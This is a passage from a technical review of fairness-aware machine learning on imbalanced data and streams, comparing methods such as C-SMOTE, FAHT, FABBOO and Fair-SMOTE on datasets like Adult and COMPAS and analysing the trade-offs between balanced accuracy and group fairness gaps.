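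On NYPD, which contains New York police records with felonies as the positive class, C-SMOTE raised balanced accuracy by four points but reversed the gap between men and women. The untreated booster predicted a felony more often for men, by 0.8 points, and C-SMOTE predicted one more often for women, by 14.8. Badar and colleagues reran C-SMOTE and found a gap of 4.0 points in the usual direction. Their true positive rates were also much higher than the earlier ones, at 97% compared with 43% for C-SMOTE and 99% compared with 6% for the untreated booster. The positive class may have been switched in some of these runs, so the reversal is uncertain. On Adult, their figures for C-SMOTE agree with the earlier ones, with a balanced accuracy of 78.0% and a gap of 32.4 points. The two teams share a researcher, Vasileios Iosifidis, so the second set of results is not fully independent.

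### The two gaps side by side

Iosifidis and colleagues report the equal opportunity gap in a separate table. Comparing the two tables gives the percentage-point difference between C-SMOTE and the untreated booster on each measure.

| Dataset | Statistical parity gap, booster → C-SMOTE | Equal opportunity gap, booster → C-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 17.8 → 32.4 | 19.1 → 13.7 |
| Bank | 3.2 → 7.7 | 6.2 → 1.8 |
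| KDD Census | 3.8 → 11.6 | 15.1 → 8.4 |
| Law School | 1.6 → 2.2 | 5.9 → 2.6 |
| Default | 2.0 → 2.0 | 1.3 → 1.5 |
| NYPD | 0.8 → −14.8 | 1.3 → −16.3 |
| COMPAS | 27.3 → 20.8 | 27.9 → 20.1 |
| Loan | 5.6 → 3.6 | 5.3 → 5.1 |
| Synthetic | 8.0 → 26.1 | 5.2 → 16.2 |

With C-SMOTE, the parity gap is wider and the equal opportunity gap is narrower on Adult, Bank, KDD Census and Law School, as in the earlier example with normally distributed scores. Both gaps are narrower on COMPAS and Loan, where C-SMOTE had little to balance because the classes are nearly equal in size.

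The paper omits its results on false positive rates on the grounds that they were similar to those for equal opportunity. That is probably not true for C-SMOTE on Adult. The true positive rates, the balanced accuracies, the two gaps and the known size of each group-class cell imply a false positive rate gap of about 7 points for the booster and about 24 for C-SMOTE. Dablain and colleagues measured a similar rise, from 7 to 29 points, when they applied plain SMOTE to a support vector machine.

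These results don't isolate the effect of oversampling, because the underlying learners differ. The booster combines a series of trees that correct each other's mistakes, while C-SMOTE was used with a random forest. A test of oversampling alone would run the same forest with and without C-SMOTE and measure the gaps between groups both times. Iosifidis and colleagues recorded groups but did not run such pairs, and Bernardo and colleagues ran them without recording groups. The settings also seem to matter a great deal. On the bank marketing data, the original C-SMOTE paper reports a true positive rate of 38% with an adaptive random forest, and the 2021 comparison reports 82%.

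Lammers and colleagues later built a fairness-aware successor to C-SMOTE, called CFSMOTE.

### Small gaps from missed cases

C-SMOTE finds many more positives, often with a wider parity gap. Some fairness methods for streams keep the gap small but find hardly any positives.

FAHT (Fairness-Aware Hoeffding Tree) is the clearest case. An ordinary Hoeffding tree splits people on the feature that best separates the classes, which it measures by information gain. Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, multiply this by a fairness gain, the amount by which the split reduces the statistical parity gap in the labels:

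fairness gain = |gap before the split| − weighted average of |gap| within the branches

If a split leaves the gap unchanged, FAHT uses information gain alone. On the Adult dataset, the new rule made the tree split first on age instead of capital gains, which men are more likely to have.

Zhang and Ntoutsi report only accuracy and statistical parity. On Adult, FAHT reduced the parity gap from 22.6 to 16.3 points while accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.8%. On KDD Census, the gap fell from 6.8 to 3.2 points and accuracy from 95.1% to 94.3%, which is only 0.5 points above the accuracy of a rule that labels everyone a low earner (93.8%).

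To test whether FAHT benefits women, they also counted the women whose predictions differed between the two trees. Their table doesn't make entirely clear which tree is in the rows, but on either reading FAHT gave fewer women a positive prediction than the ordinary tree did on one of the two datasets. On the likelier reading, that dataset is KDD Census, where the number fell from 1,787 to 1,388 among about 156,000 women. Combined with the parity gaps, these counts imply that the share of men given a positive prediction fell from about 8% to about 4%. The gap would then have halved because FAHT predicted high incomes for fewer people of both sexes, especially men.

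The 2021 comparison, which includes true positive rates, shows the same failure on other datasets. Parity gaps are again in points.

| Dataset | FAHT: true positive rate | FAHT: parity gap | Untreated booster: true positive rate | Untreated booster: parity gap | FABBOO: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYPD | 0.4% | −0.1 | 6.0% | 0.8 | 51.0% |
| Law School | 8.3% | 0.9 | 15.8% | 1.6 | 60.0% |
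| Bank | 27.7% | 2.3 | 31.9% | 3.2 | 76.7% |
| Default | 28.7% | 1.6 | 31.2% | 2.0 | 55.4% |

On NYPD, FAHT predicted a felony in only about 0.2% of cases. If the two groups were the same size, the parity gap could not have exceeded 0.4 points, even if all those predictions had gone to one group. Under the same assumption, the actual gap of 0.07 points would mean a disparate impact ratio of about 0.7. FAHT's balanced accuracy was 50.1%, practically the same as that of a classifier that always predicts the negative class.

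FABBOO's class weights helped it find more positives without widening the parity gap. On NYPD, a version without the weights found only 6% of the felonies, while the full method found 51%, and both had a parity gap of almost zero. On Adult, the weights raised the true positive rate from 60% to 71% and left the gap at 0.2 points.

In *FABBOO*, the shorter first paper on the method, Iosifidis and Ntoutsi had already called such low discrimination scores an artifact of low prediction rates for the rare class. The observation comes from earlier work on fixed data. *AdaFair* (2019) describes a fairness-aware booster that reached parity even without optimising balanced error, but with low true positive rates and high true negative rates. *Parity-based Cumulative Fairness-aware Boosting* (2022) is a longer account of that method. After training, its booster keeps the number of small classifiers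 that gives the lowest balanced error.

Later work on streams found the same thing. Badar and colleagues warn that a learner can reach a low discrimination score by misclassifying the rare class. In one of their experiments, a naive Bayes classifier had a parity gap of 38.9 points on Adult and found 77% of high earners. Correcting only the gap reduced it to 0.2 points, but the classifier then found just 62% of high earners. Adding class weights brought this back to 76%, with a gap below 0.1 points and a balanced accuracy of 78.6%. Sadeghi (2023), in the thesis *Towards Fairness-aware Online Machine Learning from Imbalanced Data Streams*, also criticises earlier fairness methods for ignoring class imbalance, and adds that most stream methods handle only one protected attribute, which can leave smaller subgroups, such as women of one ethnicity, worse off.

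### Most of these streams are shuffled files

The rows of Adult have no meaningful time order, so researchers shuffle them and feed them in one by one to create a stream. Zhang and Ntoutsi did this with both of their datasets. Iosifidis and colleagues did it with six of their eight real datasets and averaged the results over ten shuffles. The other two, Loan and NYPD, have a time order, as does their synthetic dataset, which contains five artificial drifts.

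Shuffling a dataset spreads any change over time evenly through the file, so it normally removes concept drift. Bernardo and colleagues shuffled their real datasets with the stated aim of introducing drift, but their overview lists no drift in six of the eight. Experiments on shuffled data can show how well a method learns from one example at a time, but they provide little evidence about what happens to the gaps between groups when the population changes. *Online and Customizable Fairness-aware Learning* (2020) describes FAHT as a method for stationary streams, which have no drift, and pairs it with a second algorithm for streams that change.

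Iosifidis and colleagues tested FABBOO on artificial streams in which the features, the share of positives or the size of the bias changed over time. FABBOO sets the women's threshold using a window of examples. After a gradual drift, windows of 5,000 or more still contained outdated cases and left larger parity gaps than a window of 500. The best memory length for the class weights depended on the stream. A very short memory made the weights erratic, while a very long one lowered the true positive rate when the positive class changed from rare to common and back.

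The usual evaluation also assumes that the true label arrives immediately. Awad and Sengar (2026) note in *When Does Oversampling Help?* that a fraud label may arrive only after a chargeback, and a clinical label only after a follow-up visit. They tested 15 stream classifiers with delayed labels on six synthetic and six real streams, and let the classifiers predict each waiting case again after learning from labels that had arrived in the meantime. On streams with drift, these repeated predictions recovered much of the performance lost to the delay. Oversampling methods such as C-SMOTE and VFC-SMOTE detectably increased that recovery in only one configuration on real data, although some oversamplers still had better overall scores on the synthetic streams.

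Awad and Sengar did not measure gaps between groups, but delayed labels would affect FABBOO's two fairness goals differently. The statistical parity gap does not depend on true labels, so FABBOO can update it after each prediction. It can update the equal opportunity gap only once the true labels arrive. For both goals, FABBOO sets the women's threshold using women whose positive labels have already arrived, so with a long delay the threshold would reflect an earlier population.

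## When do balanced accuracy and group fairness have to conflict?

On the Adult dataset, FABBOO removed almost all of the parity gap that C-SMOTE left, but its balanced accuracy was 1.8 points lower. Whether a better method could have avoided that loss depends on the highest balanced accuracy a classifier can reach with and without a fairness constraint.

### The rule that maximises balanced accuracy

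Suppose a classifier knows each person's true probability η of being positive, given that person's features. The population has N people, and a share π of them are positive. Predicting "positive" for one more person raises the true positive rate by 1/(πN) if the person is positive, and raises the false positive rate by 1/((1 − π)N) if not. Balanced accuracy gives each rate a weight of one half, so the expected change is

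½ × [η/(πN) − (1 − η)/((1 − π)N)] = (η − π) / (2π(1 − π)N)

The change is positive exactly when η is greater than π, so the best rule is to predict "positive" for everyone whose probability exceeds the overall share of positives, which is 23.9% on Adult. Balancing the classes gives an ideal classifier the same threshold, which is why it raises balanced accuracy.

Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, treat maximising balanced accuracy as a special case of cost-sensitive classification. It is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of errors, with weight π (the share of positives) on each false positive and 1 − π on each false negative. On Adult, these weights are 0.239 and 0.761.

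The rule that maximizes balanced accuracy uses the same threshold for everyone. Sex can affect a person's probability, but a woman and a man who both have a probability of 30% receive the same prediction. Any fairness constraint that requires different thresholds for women and men therefore lowers balanced accuracy.

### What different thresholds cost

Menon and Williamson add a penalty for the gap between groups and work out the new optimal rule. If the classifier can see sex and the penalty concerns statistical parity, the thresholds on Adult become

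men: 23.9% + λ × women's share of the population
women: 23.9% − λ × men's share of the population

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the classifier can't see sex, each person's threshold depends on the estimated probability that the person is a man. With λ = 0.1, someone who is certainly a man needs a probability of 27.2%, and someone equally likely to be a man or a woman needs 22.2%. Redundant encodings such as Adult's family column would therefore affect the threshold.

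By the formula for one person, each changed prediction lowers balanced accuracy in proportion to the distance between that person's probability and the common threshold of 23.9%, so changes near the threshold barely reduce it.

An invented population with Adult's group sizes and base rates shows the size of the effect. The classifier uses each person's sex and a normally distributed score with variance 1, whose mean is 1.5 higher for positives than for negatives in both sexes. The table gives the best possible classifier under each constraint. A negative gap means the rate is higher for women.

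| Constraint | Balanced accuracy | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 32.5 points | 28.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Equalized odds | 77.3% | 10.6 points | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical parity | 75.9% | 0 | −9.1 points | −10.8 points |

Statistical parity lowers balanced accuracy by 2.9 points here and needs thresholds of about 32% for men and 7% for women. Balanced accuracy falls faster as the gap closes. Thresholds of 28.0% and 15.7% narrow the parity gap from 32.5 to about 21 points and lower balanced accuracy by only half a point, while closing the remaining 21 points lowers it by a further 2.4. Menon and Williamson prove that this trade-off curve is always convex, so each further point of parity lowers balanced accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

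The balanced accuracies and parity gaps in the first and last rows are close to those of C-SMOTE and FABBOO on Adult. Some of the resemblance is chance, because C-SMOTE's equal opportunity gap was only 13.7 points. Still, even an ideal method would have to lose about two points of balanced accuracy in a population like this one.

### Statistical parity conflicts with accuracy when base rates differ

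The share of a group that a classifier predicts positive is

base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR = FPR + base rate × (TPR − FPR)

If men and women have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting women's share from men's leaves (TPR − FPR) × the difference in base rates. Since balanced accuracy is (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, TPR − FPR equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. So with equal error rates,

parity gap = (2 × balanced accuracy − 1) × difference in base rates

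On Adult the base rates differ by 19.5 points.

| Balanced accuracy | Parity gap on Adult with equal error rates |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 3.9 points |
| 70% | 7.8 points |
| 78% | 10.9 points |
| 90% | 15.6 points |
| 100% | 19.5 points |

A more accurate classifier therefore has a wider gap. Lammers and colleagues measured a gap of 30.8 points for C-SMOTE on Adult at a balanced accuracy of 78.4%. The formula gives about 11 points at that accuracy, and the other 20 come from unequal error rates.

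The gap can be split more exactly when the error rates differ:

parity gap = difference in base rates × (average TPR − average FPR) + average base rate × TPR gap + (1 − average base rate) × FPR gap

Here "average" means the plain average of the two groups' figures. In the FABBOO comparison, the three parts of the 32.4-point gap are about 10.6, 2.8 and 19.0 points. Most of C-SMOTE's gap on Adult therefore arises because it predicts high incomes much more often for low-earning men than for low-earning women.

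Parity is still possible at a good balanced accuracy if the error rates differ in the other direction. Suppose a classifier has FABBOO's balanced accuracy of 76.3%, no parity gap and equal true positive rates for women and men. It must then give low-earning women a positive prediction about 13 percentage points more often than low-earning men.

Even someone who knew every income in Adult could not combine statistical parity with perfect accuracy. The best option would be to label all 9,918 high-earning men and all 1,769 high-earning women correctly, and wrongly label about 3,150 low-earning women as high earners to match the 30.4% of men given that label. This would give a balanced accuracy of 95.8%, the highest that any classifier with statistical parity on Adult can reach.

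Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove that a classifier can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if the groups' base rates are equal or its TPR equals its FPR, which makes it no better than a random draw. Their invented example is a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of its 6,000 experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of its 2,000 young workers. The balanced accuracies below follow from their figures. Each pair of rates lists experienced workers first.

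| Case | TPR | FPR | Share preselected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 50% |
| B | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% | 70% |
| C | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% | 78% |
| D | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% | 59% |

Only the random draw in case A satisfies all the criteria. Case C satisfies both parity and equal opportunity, but young workers who would not repay are preselected two and a half times as often as experienced workers who would not repay. Its balanced accuracy is higher than case B's only because it assumes a more precise classifier for experienced workers.

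For risk profiling, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a check equivalent to statistical parity and does not explicitly mention error rates. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, advise auditors to compare base rates before relying on this check, because error rates can be equal when parity fails and unequal when it holds.

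### Equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on how predictable each group is

A perfect classifier satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds, so the conflict between these criteria and balanced accuracy shrinks to zero as predictions approach perfection, but the conflict with statistical parity remains.

When a classifier is imperfect, closing a fairness gap can lower balanced accuracy for two reasons. The first is a difference in base rates. In the invented population above, the score was equally informative about both sexes, but a single probability threshold produced an equal opportunity gap of 28.5 points because a woman needed a higher score than a man to reach the same probability. Removing that gap lowered balanced accuracy by 1.5 points.

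The other source is a group whose outcomes are harder to predict. Hardt and colleagues explain it with ROC curves, which plot a classifier's TPR against its FPR as the threshold moves. Each group has its own curve. An analyst can also reach points below the curve, down to the diagonal where TPR equals FPR, by tossing a weighted coin to choose between two thresholds. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which has to lie on or below both curves, so the group with the lower curve limits the TPR and FPR that both groups can have.

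Suppose there are as many men as women and their base rates are equal, but positives score on average 1.5 higher than negatives among men and only 1.0 higher among women.

| Constraint | Men's TPR and FPR | Women's TPR and FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3%, 22.7% | 69.1%, 30.9% | 73.2% |
| Equal opportunity | 74.0%, 19.5% | 74.0%, 36.0% | 73.1% |
| Equalized odds | 69.1%, 30.9% | 69.1%, 30.9% | 69.1% |

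Requiring equal opportunity barely lowers balanced accuracy, but it widens the gap in false positive rates between men and women from 8 to 16.5 points. Requiring equalized odds lowers balanced accuracy by four points and does not help women, because it only makes the classifier as bad for men as it already is for women.

A larger study of credit scores shows the same ordering. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003 to calculate the profit of a lender that loses about 4.6 times as much by lending to a defaulter as by turning away a good customer. The scores were less predictive for Asian, Hispanic and Black people than for white people.

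| Rule for setting thresholds | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for all races | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

The percentages measure profit rather than balanced accuracy, and the positive class here, people who repay, is the common one, so the percentages don't carry over to rare classes. Hardt and colleagues argue that this cost is useful because it falls on the lender, who, unlike the applicants, can reduce it by collecting better data about the groups it predicts poorly.

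Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues prove that the best classifier under equal opportunity is the best unconstrained classifier with its threshold set separately for each group. Their method needs labelled data to estimate the probabilities but can set the thresholds with unlabelled data.

### The accounting identity

The results so far concern yes-or-no predictions. Many systems produce a risk score instead, and the conflict then takes another form. A score is calibrated within groups if, for example, 30% of the women with a score of 30% turn out to be positive, and the same is true of the men. It is balanced if positive women have the same average score as positive men, and negative women have the same average score as negative men.

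Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show that for any score that is calibrated overall,

imbalance + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × (men's share of positives − men's share of negatives)

The terms on the left are sums of the gaps between men and women, with more weight where both groups are well represented. Men make up 84.9% of the positives and 61.2% of the negatives in the Adult dataset, so the last factor, the difference between these shares, is 0.237. If a score has a mean squared error of 0.10 and is calibrated for both sexes, imbalance accounts for the whole total, and men's average score is about 11 points higher than that of women in the same income class. Halving the error would halve this difference.

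Both kinds of unfairness can be zero only if the score makes no errors or the base rates are equal. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved this in 2016, and the identity also gives the amount of unfairness that must remain in every other case. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues show in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration within groups is compatible with equalizing only one error rate across groups, such as the false negative rate. An analyst can still meet both requirements by enforcing them at different stages, with calibration within groups applied to the score and equal error rates applied to the final decisions.

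Oversampled models are usually not calibrated, so the identity doesn't apply to their raw scores. But Elzayn and Goldin give a version for any yes-or-no classifier. It replaces each prediction with the actual share of positives among people who received that prediction, and measures miscalibration by how much those shares differ between groups.

In the earlier normal-score example, lowering the threshold raised balanced accuracy by more than seven points but barely changed the mean squared error, which went from 0.135 to 0.136. Under this version of the identity, total unfairness therefore stayed about the same, but the share due to unequal true and false positive rates grew from 26% to 43%. Balanced accuracy can thus rise substantially without any of the reduction in unfairness that the identity implies for better predictions.

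Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing with four kinds of classifier. As they gave the classifiers more features, error and total unfairness both fell. When fairness methods from two widely used toolkits reduced one kind of unfairness, they tended to increase the other. They also tended to lower accuracy, which raised the total. A small total doesn't guarantee that every gap is small, because a gap against women can cancel a gap against men.

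### Better information can improve both

Menon and Williamson's cost curve assumes a fixed set of features. Adding useful features changes the curve, so a classifier can become both more accurate and fairer. The largest test of this idea is *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), which examines the house price assessments that US counties use to set property taxes. It covers 26 million sales from 2018 to 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 counties.

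In their study, an assessment is unfair if it is regressive, meaning that owners of cheaper homes pay tax on a larger share of the home's value. One of their three measures divides the average ratio of assessment to price by the ratio of the average assessment to the average price. For example, if a county assesses a $100,000 house at $120,000 and a $400,000 house at $360,000, the result is 1.05 / 0.96 = 1.09. Anything above 1.03 counts as regressive. By another of the measures, 98% of counties had regressive assessments, mainly because assessors have little information about each house, so their estimates fall closer to the average and overvalue cheap homes.

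The researchers ran two experiments, both tested on each county's most recent year of sales:

- In 2,059 counties, they compared a model with three property characteristics to one with up to twelve more. Accuracy and fairness changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in 907 of them.
- In 1,619 counties without caps on assessment increases, they added census data about the neighbourhood to a model based on the existing assessments. Accuracy and fairness changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229, and nine showed a trade-off.

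Most counties in the census experiment showed no significant change, so the finding that trade-offs were rare applies only to the counties that did change. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of properties in the top fifth by sale price appealed their assessments four times as often as those in the bottom fifth. A successful appeal usually lowers an assessment that was too high, so appeals can make assessments more accurate while making the tax more regressive.

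The study provides little evidence about the gaps that SMOTE creates, because it predicts prices rather than a rare class and compares cheap homes with expensive ones rather than protected groups. Its neighbourhood results by race are encouraging, since the census data lowered assessments on average where more than about 30% of residents were Black, but the results don't identify individual owners. Smith and colleagues also caution that trade-offs may be more common where assessors already work near the limit of what their data allow. Elzayn and Goldin show that the tight link between accuracy and total unfairness holds for yes-or-no outcomes but can fail for numerical ones such as prices.

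### Biased samples and biased labels

A measured loss of accuracy can also mislead if the test data don't represent the people the classifier will be used on. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, studied training data in which one group is under-represented. They trained logistic regression on COMPAS with and without an equalized odds constraint, over 100 train-test splits, and tested it on two kinds of data.

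| Test data | Accuracy without the constraint | Accuracy with the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Same group proportions as the training data | 66.8% | 66.0% |
| Four equally large groups by sex and race | 63.4% | 65.2% |

The constraint lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on data like the training data and raised it by 1.8 points on the balanced data. The pattern was the same on the Adult dataset. But their theory also shows that fairness constraints can lower accuracy in the target population, especially if it resembles the training data. A constraint like equalized odds can fully correct for the under-representation if the best classifier for the target population is fair and the bias changed only the mix of groups within each class. If the data lack high-earning women in particular, the overall share of high earners is also wrong, so that guarantee no longer applies.

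Biased labels are a different problem. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women are qualified for a job, but past managers recorded 100 of the qualified women as unqualified. The recorded base rates are then 30% for men and 20% for women.

| Classifier | Parity gap | Balanced accuracy on recorded labels | Balanced accuracy on true qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects everyone recorded as qualified | 10 points | 100% | 91.7% |
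| Selects everyone truly qualified | 0 | 96.7% | 100% |

On the recorded labels, parity appears to cost 3.3 points. Measured against the truth, it gains 8.3.

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan criticise researchers for acknowledging label bias when they design fair models but ignoring it when they evaluate them. They added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias to data and evaluated six models on biased and unbiased test sets. Once they accounted for the bias, fairness often improved accuracy. However, all of their data were synthetic, and a NeurIPS reviewer objected that their proposed method relies on unlabelled data that are assumed to be fair. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined the results and found that reweighing, which changes the weights of training examples, corrected selection bias but not label bias.

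*ABCFair* (2024) supports the argument with results from a school performance dataset that has both biased and unbiased labels. It trained several fairness methods on the biased labels. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the biased labels, but more accurate when tested on the unbiased ones. Methods that appeared to give the better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

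Few datasets have a second set of labels, and without one the bias usually can't be detected. In the job example, the recorded data would look the same if only 200 women really were qualified and the managers had made no mistakes. Parity would then lower accuracy, and the first classifier would be the correct one.

Hardt and colleagues prove a related result about scores. In one of their scenarios, the most accurate score for predicting loan repayment uses financial history and race, or a stand-in for race such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which is correlated with race, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. People may judge these scores very differently, but the joint distribution of outcome, race and score is the same in both scenarios, so no test based on those three variables can distinguish them. Adding the features to the test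 doesn't help without assumptions about what causes what.

To argue that labels are biased, one therefore has to know how they were produced. Bargh and colleagues contrast loan repayment, which a bank can observe, with past hiring decisions, which may contain the discrimination that the classifier is supposed to avoid. Adult's labels are recorded incomes, which can be accurate even if employers underpaid women. If they are accurate, a parity constraint would make the classifier worse at predicting income, and the bias argument would apply only if an analyst were using income as a proxy for something else, such as skill.

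## Does oversampling each group and class separately remove the conflict?

Plain SMOTE ignores sex, so women remain 15.1% of the high earners in the Adult training data. An obvious fix is to oversample women and men separately. Fair-SMOTE, by Chakraborty and colleagues, splits the training data into the four combinations of sex and class and adds synthetic examples until each is as large as the largest. Fair Oversampling, by Dablain and colleagues, makes the two classes equal in size within each sex but leaves more men than women.

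| Adult training data | Real | Plain SMOTE | Fair Oversampling | Fair-SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, high income | 9,918 | 31,531 | 22,732 | 22,732 |
| Women, high income | 1,769 | 5,624 | 14,423 | 22,732 |
| Men, low income | 22,732 | 22,732 | 22,732 | 22,732 |
| Women, low income | 14,423 | 14,423 | 14,423 | 22,732 |
| Synthetic examples | 0 | 25,468 | 25,468 | 42,086 |
| Men's base rate | 30.4% | 58.1% | 50% | 50% |
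| Women's base rate | 10.9% | 28.1% | 50% | 50% |

Fair Oversampling adds as many examples as plain SMOTE, but about half of them are women, compared with 15% for plain SMOTE. Fair-SMOTE creates almost 21,000 high-earning women, about twelve for each real one.

### A separate threshold for each sex

Both methods multiply the odds of being a high earner by 2.3 for men and by 8.2 for women. An ideal classifier that uses sex as an input would then label men as high earners if their original probability was at least 30.4%, and women if theirs was at least 10.9%. Each threshold is the base rate for that sex, so it maximises balanced accuracy within that sex. Overall balanced accuracy is highest with a single threshold of 23.9%, so balancing within groups has to lower it somewhat.

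The invented population from the previous section shows by how much. In that population, a score separates high earners from low earners equally well in both sexes.

| | One threshold, 23.9% | Each sex's own base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men's TPR | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Women's TPR | 54.9% | 77.3% |
| Men's FPR | 29.7% | 22.7% |
| Women's FPR | 8.4% | 22.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Statistical parity gap | 32.5 points | 10.6 points |

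Balancing within groups achieves equalized odds here but lowers balanced accuracy by 1.5 points. The true positive rate rises by 22 points for women and falls by 6 for men, and low-earning women receive almost three times as many false positives as before.

Oversampling each group and class separately works this well only because the score is equally informative about women and men. The previous section also described a population with equal base rates in which the score separated the classes less well among women. Balancing within groups would not change the thresholds in that population, so the gaps of about 8 points in both error rates would remain. The method can remove the part of a gap that comes from different base rates, but not the part that comes from one group being harder to predict.

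Oversampling each group and class separately also distorts the predicted probabilities differently for each sex. A woman with a true probability of 10% would get a prediction of 48%, while a man with the same true probability would get 20%. Plain balancing would give both 26%.

### How Fair-SMOTE makes and removes examples

Fair-SMOTE takes a random person from a cell as the parent and finds that person's two nearest neighbours in the same cell. Each numeric feature changes with a probability of 80%, by a rule borrowed from an optimisation method called differential evolution:

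new value = parent's value + 0.8 × (first neighbour's value − second neighbour's value)

For text categories, Fair-SMOTE picks one of the three people's values at random. The earlier worked example of SMOTE had three high-earning women, aged 40, 33 and 52. With the 40-year-old as the parent, Fair-SMOTE could create a woman aged 40 + 0.8 × (33 − 52) = 24.8, younger than all three. SMOTE would have placed her age between two of theirs. In a sparse cell, where neighbours are far apart, Fair-SMOTE can therefore create people unlike any real member of the cell.

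After balancing, Fair-SMOTE removes some rows by situation testing, a technique borrowed from law. In the legal version, two applicants with almost the same qualifications, such as a man and a woman, apply for the same job, and investigators compare how the employer treats them. Chakraborty and colleagues imitate this by training a logistic regression, switching the sex recorded for each person and deleting any row whose prediction changes. In Adult, 11% of rows fail the test for sex and 3% for race. In COMPAS, 18% fail for sex and 8% for race.

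They describe the failing rows as having biased labels, but the test doesn't use the labels. Suppose being recorded as a man adds 0.8 to the log-odds in the logistic regression. A woman with a predicted probability of 40% would get 60% if she were recorded as a man, so she fails, whether or not she is a high earner. A woman with 20% would get 36% and passes. The test therefore removes people close to the threshold. It also leaves the family column unchanged, so a man recorded as a "Husband" becomes a woman recorded as a "Husband". If the classifier relies on that column instead of the sex column, no row fails.

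### Results on Adult and COMPAS

Chakraborty and colleagues ran Fair-SMOTE in the same experiment as plain SMOTE. The balanced accuracies below are approximate, calculated from their published true and false positive rates, and rounding can shift each by up to half a point. Gaps are in points.

| Dataset, attribute and learner | Balanced accuracy: untreated | SMOTE | Fair-SMOTE | Equal opportunity gap: SMOTE → Fair-SMOTE | Parity gap: SMOTE → Fair-SMOTE |
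|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex, logistic regression | 67.5% | 72.5% | 73.0% | 37 → 2 | 33 → 3 |
| Adult, sex, random forest | 72.5% | 77.0% | 74.5% | 16 → 4 | 16 → 10 |
| Adult, sex, support vector machine | 65.5% | 76.0% | 75.0% | 52 → 2 | 42 → 8 |
| Adult, race, logistic regression | 68.5% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 19 → 3 | 23 → 5 |
| Adult, race, random forest | 73.0% | 79.0% | 76.5% | 12 → 2 | 12 → 8 |
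| Adult, race, support vector machine | 66.0% | 73.5% | 72.5% | 12 → 1 | 17 → 6 |
| COMPAS, sex, logistic regression | 67.5% | 66.0% | 65.0% | 19 → 5 | 22 → 8 |
| COMPAS, sex, random forest | 65.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% | 22 → 3 | 26 → 10 |
| COMPAS, sex, support vector machine | 66.0% | 67.0% | 64.5% | 21 → 1 | 31 → 6 |
| COMPAS, race, logistic regression | 65.0% | 64.5% | 66.0% | 16 → 5 | 14 → 6 |
| COMPAS, race, random forest | 65.5% | 66.5% | 63.5% | 13 → 3 | 19 → 2 |
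| COMPAS, race, support vector machine | 66.0% | 65.5% | 64.5% | 12 → 6 | 16 → 8 |

Fair-SMOTE left no equal opportunity gap wider than 6 points, while plain SMOTE left gaps of 12 to 52 points.

The balanced accuracies support a weaker claim than Chakraborty and colleagues' conclusion that "we do not have to compromise performance anymore to achieve fairness". Compared with untreated classifiers, Fair-SMOTE raises balanced accuracy by 2 to 9.5 points on Adult but lowers it in five of the six COMPAS tests. Balanced accuracy is also lower with Fair-SMOTE than with plain SMOTE in nine of the twelve tests, and 1.2 points lower on average across all twelve. With the random forest, it is 1.5 to 3 points lower in every test. Chakraborty and colleagues count most of these differences as ties, but they tested recall, false alarms and other measures separately, which can miss a small loss on both recall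 and false alarms.

Overall accuracy falls more, from 83% to 73% on Adult with logistic regression. That is below the roughly 75% from labelling everyone a low earner. Plain SMOTE had the same problem.

The 3-point parity gap published for logistic regression on Adult looks too small. With equal error rates for men and women and a balanced accuracy of 73%, the gap should be about 9 points, and the random forest and the support vector machine come close to that. A 3-point gap would require low-earning women to receive false positives seven or eight points more often than low-earning men, but the published average odds difference is only 1 point.

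On Adult, logistic regression identifies about 71% of high-earning men and 69% of high-earning women with Fair-SMOTE, compared with 76% and 39% with plain SMOTE. The rate for men is slightly lower than with SMOTE but much higher than the 46% without any treatment.

Chakraborty and colleagues also compared Fair-SMOTE with two earlier fairness methods, using logistic regression on all ten datasets. Fairway, their own previous method, deletes ambiguous rows and then tunes the learner for both fairness and performance. Optimized Pre-processing randomly alters features and labels to reduce discrimination. On Adult with sex as the protected attribute, all three methods have an equal opportunity gap of 2 or 3 points, but Fairway finds 25% of high earners, Optimized Pre-processing 41% and Fair-SMOTE 71%. Their balanced accuracies are about 60.5%, 66% and 73%. This is better evidence for Fair-SMOTE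 than the comparison with SMOTE, since many fairness methods shrink the gaps by finding fewer positives.

### Fair Oversampling

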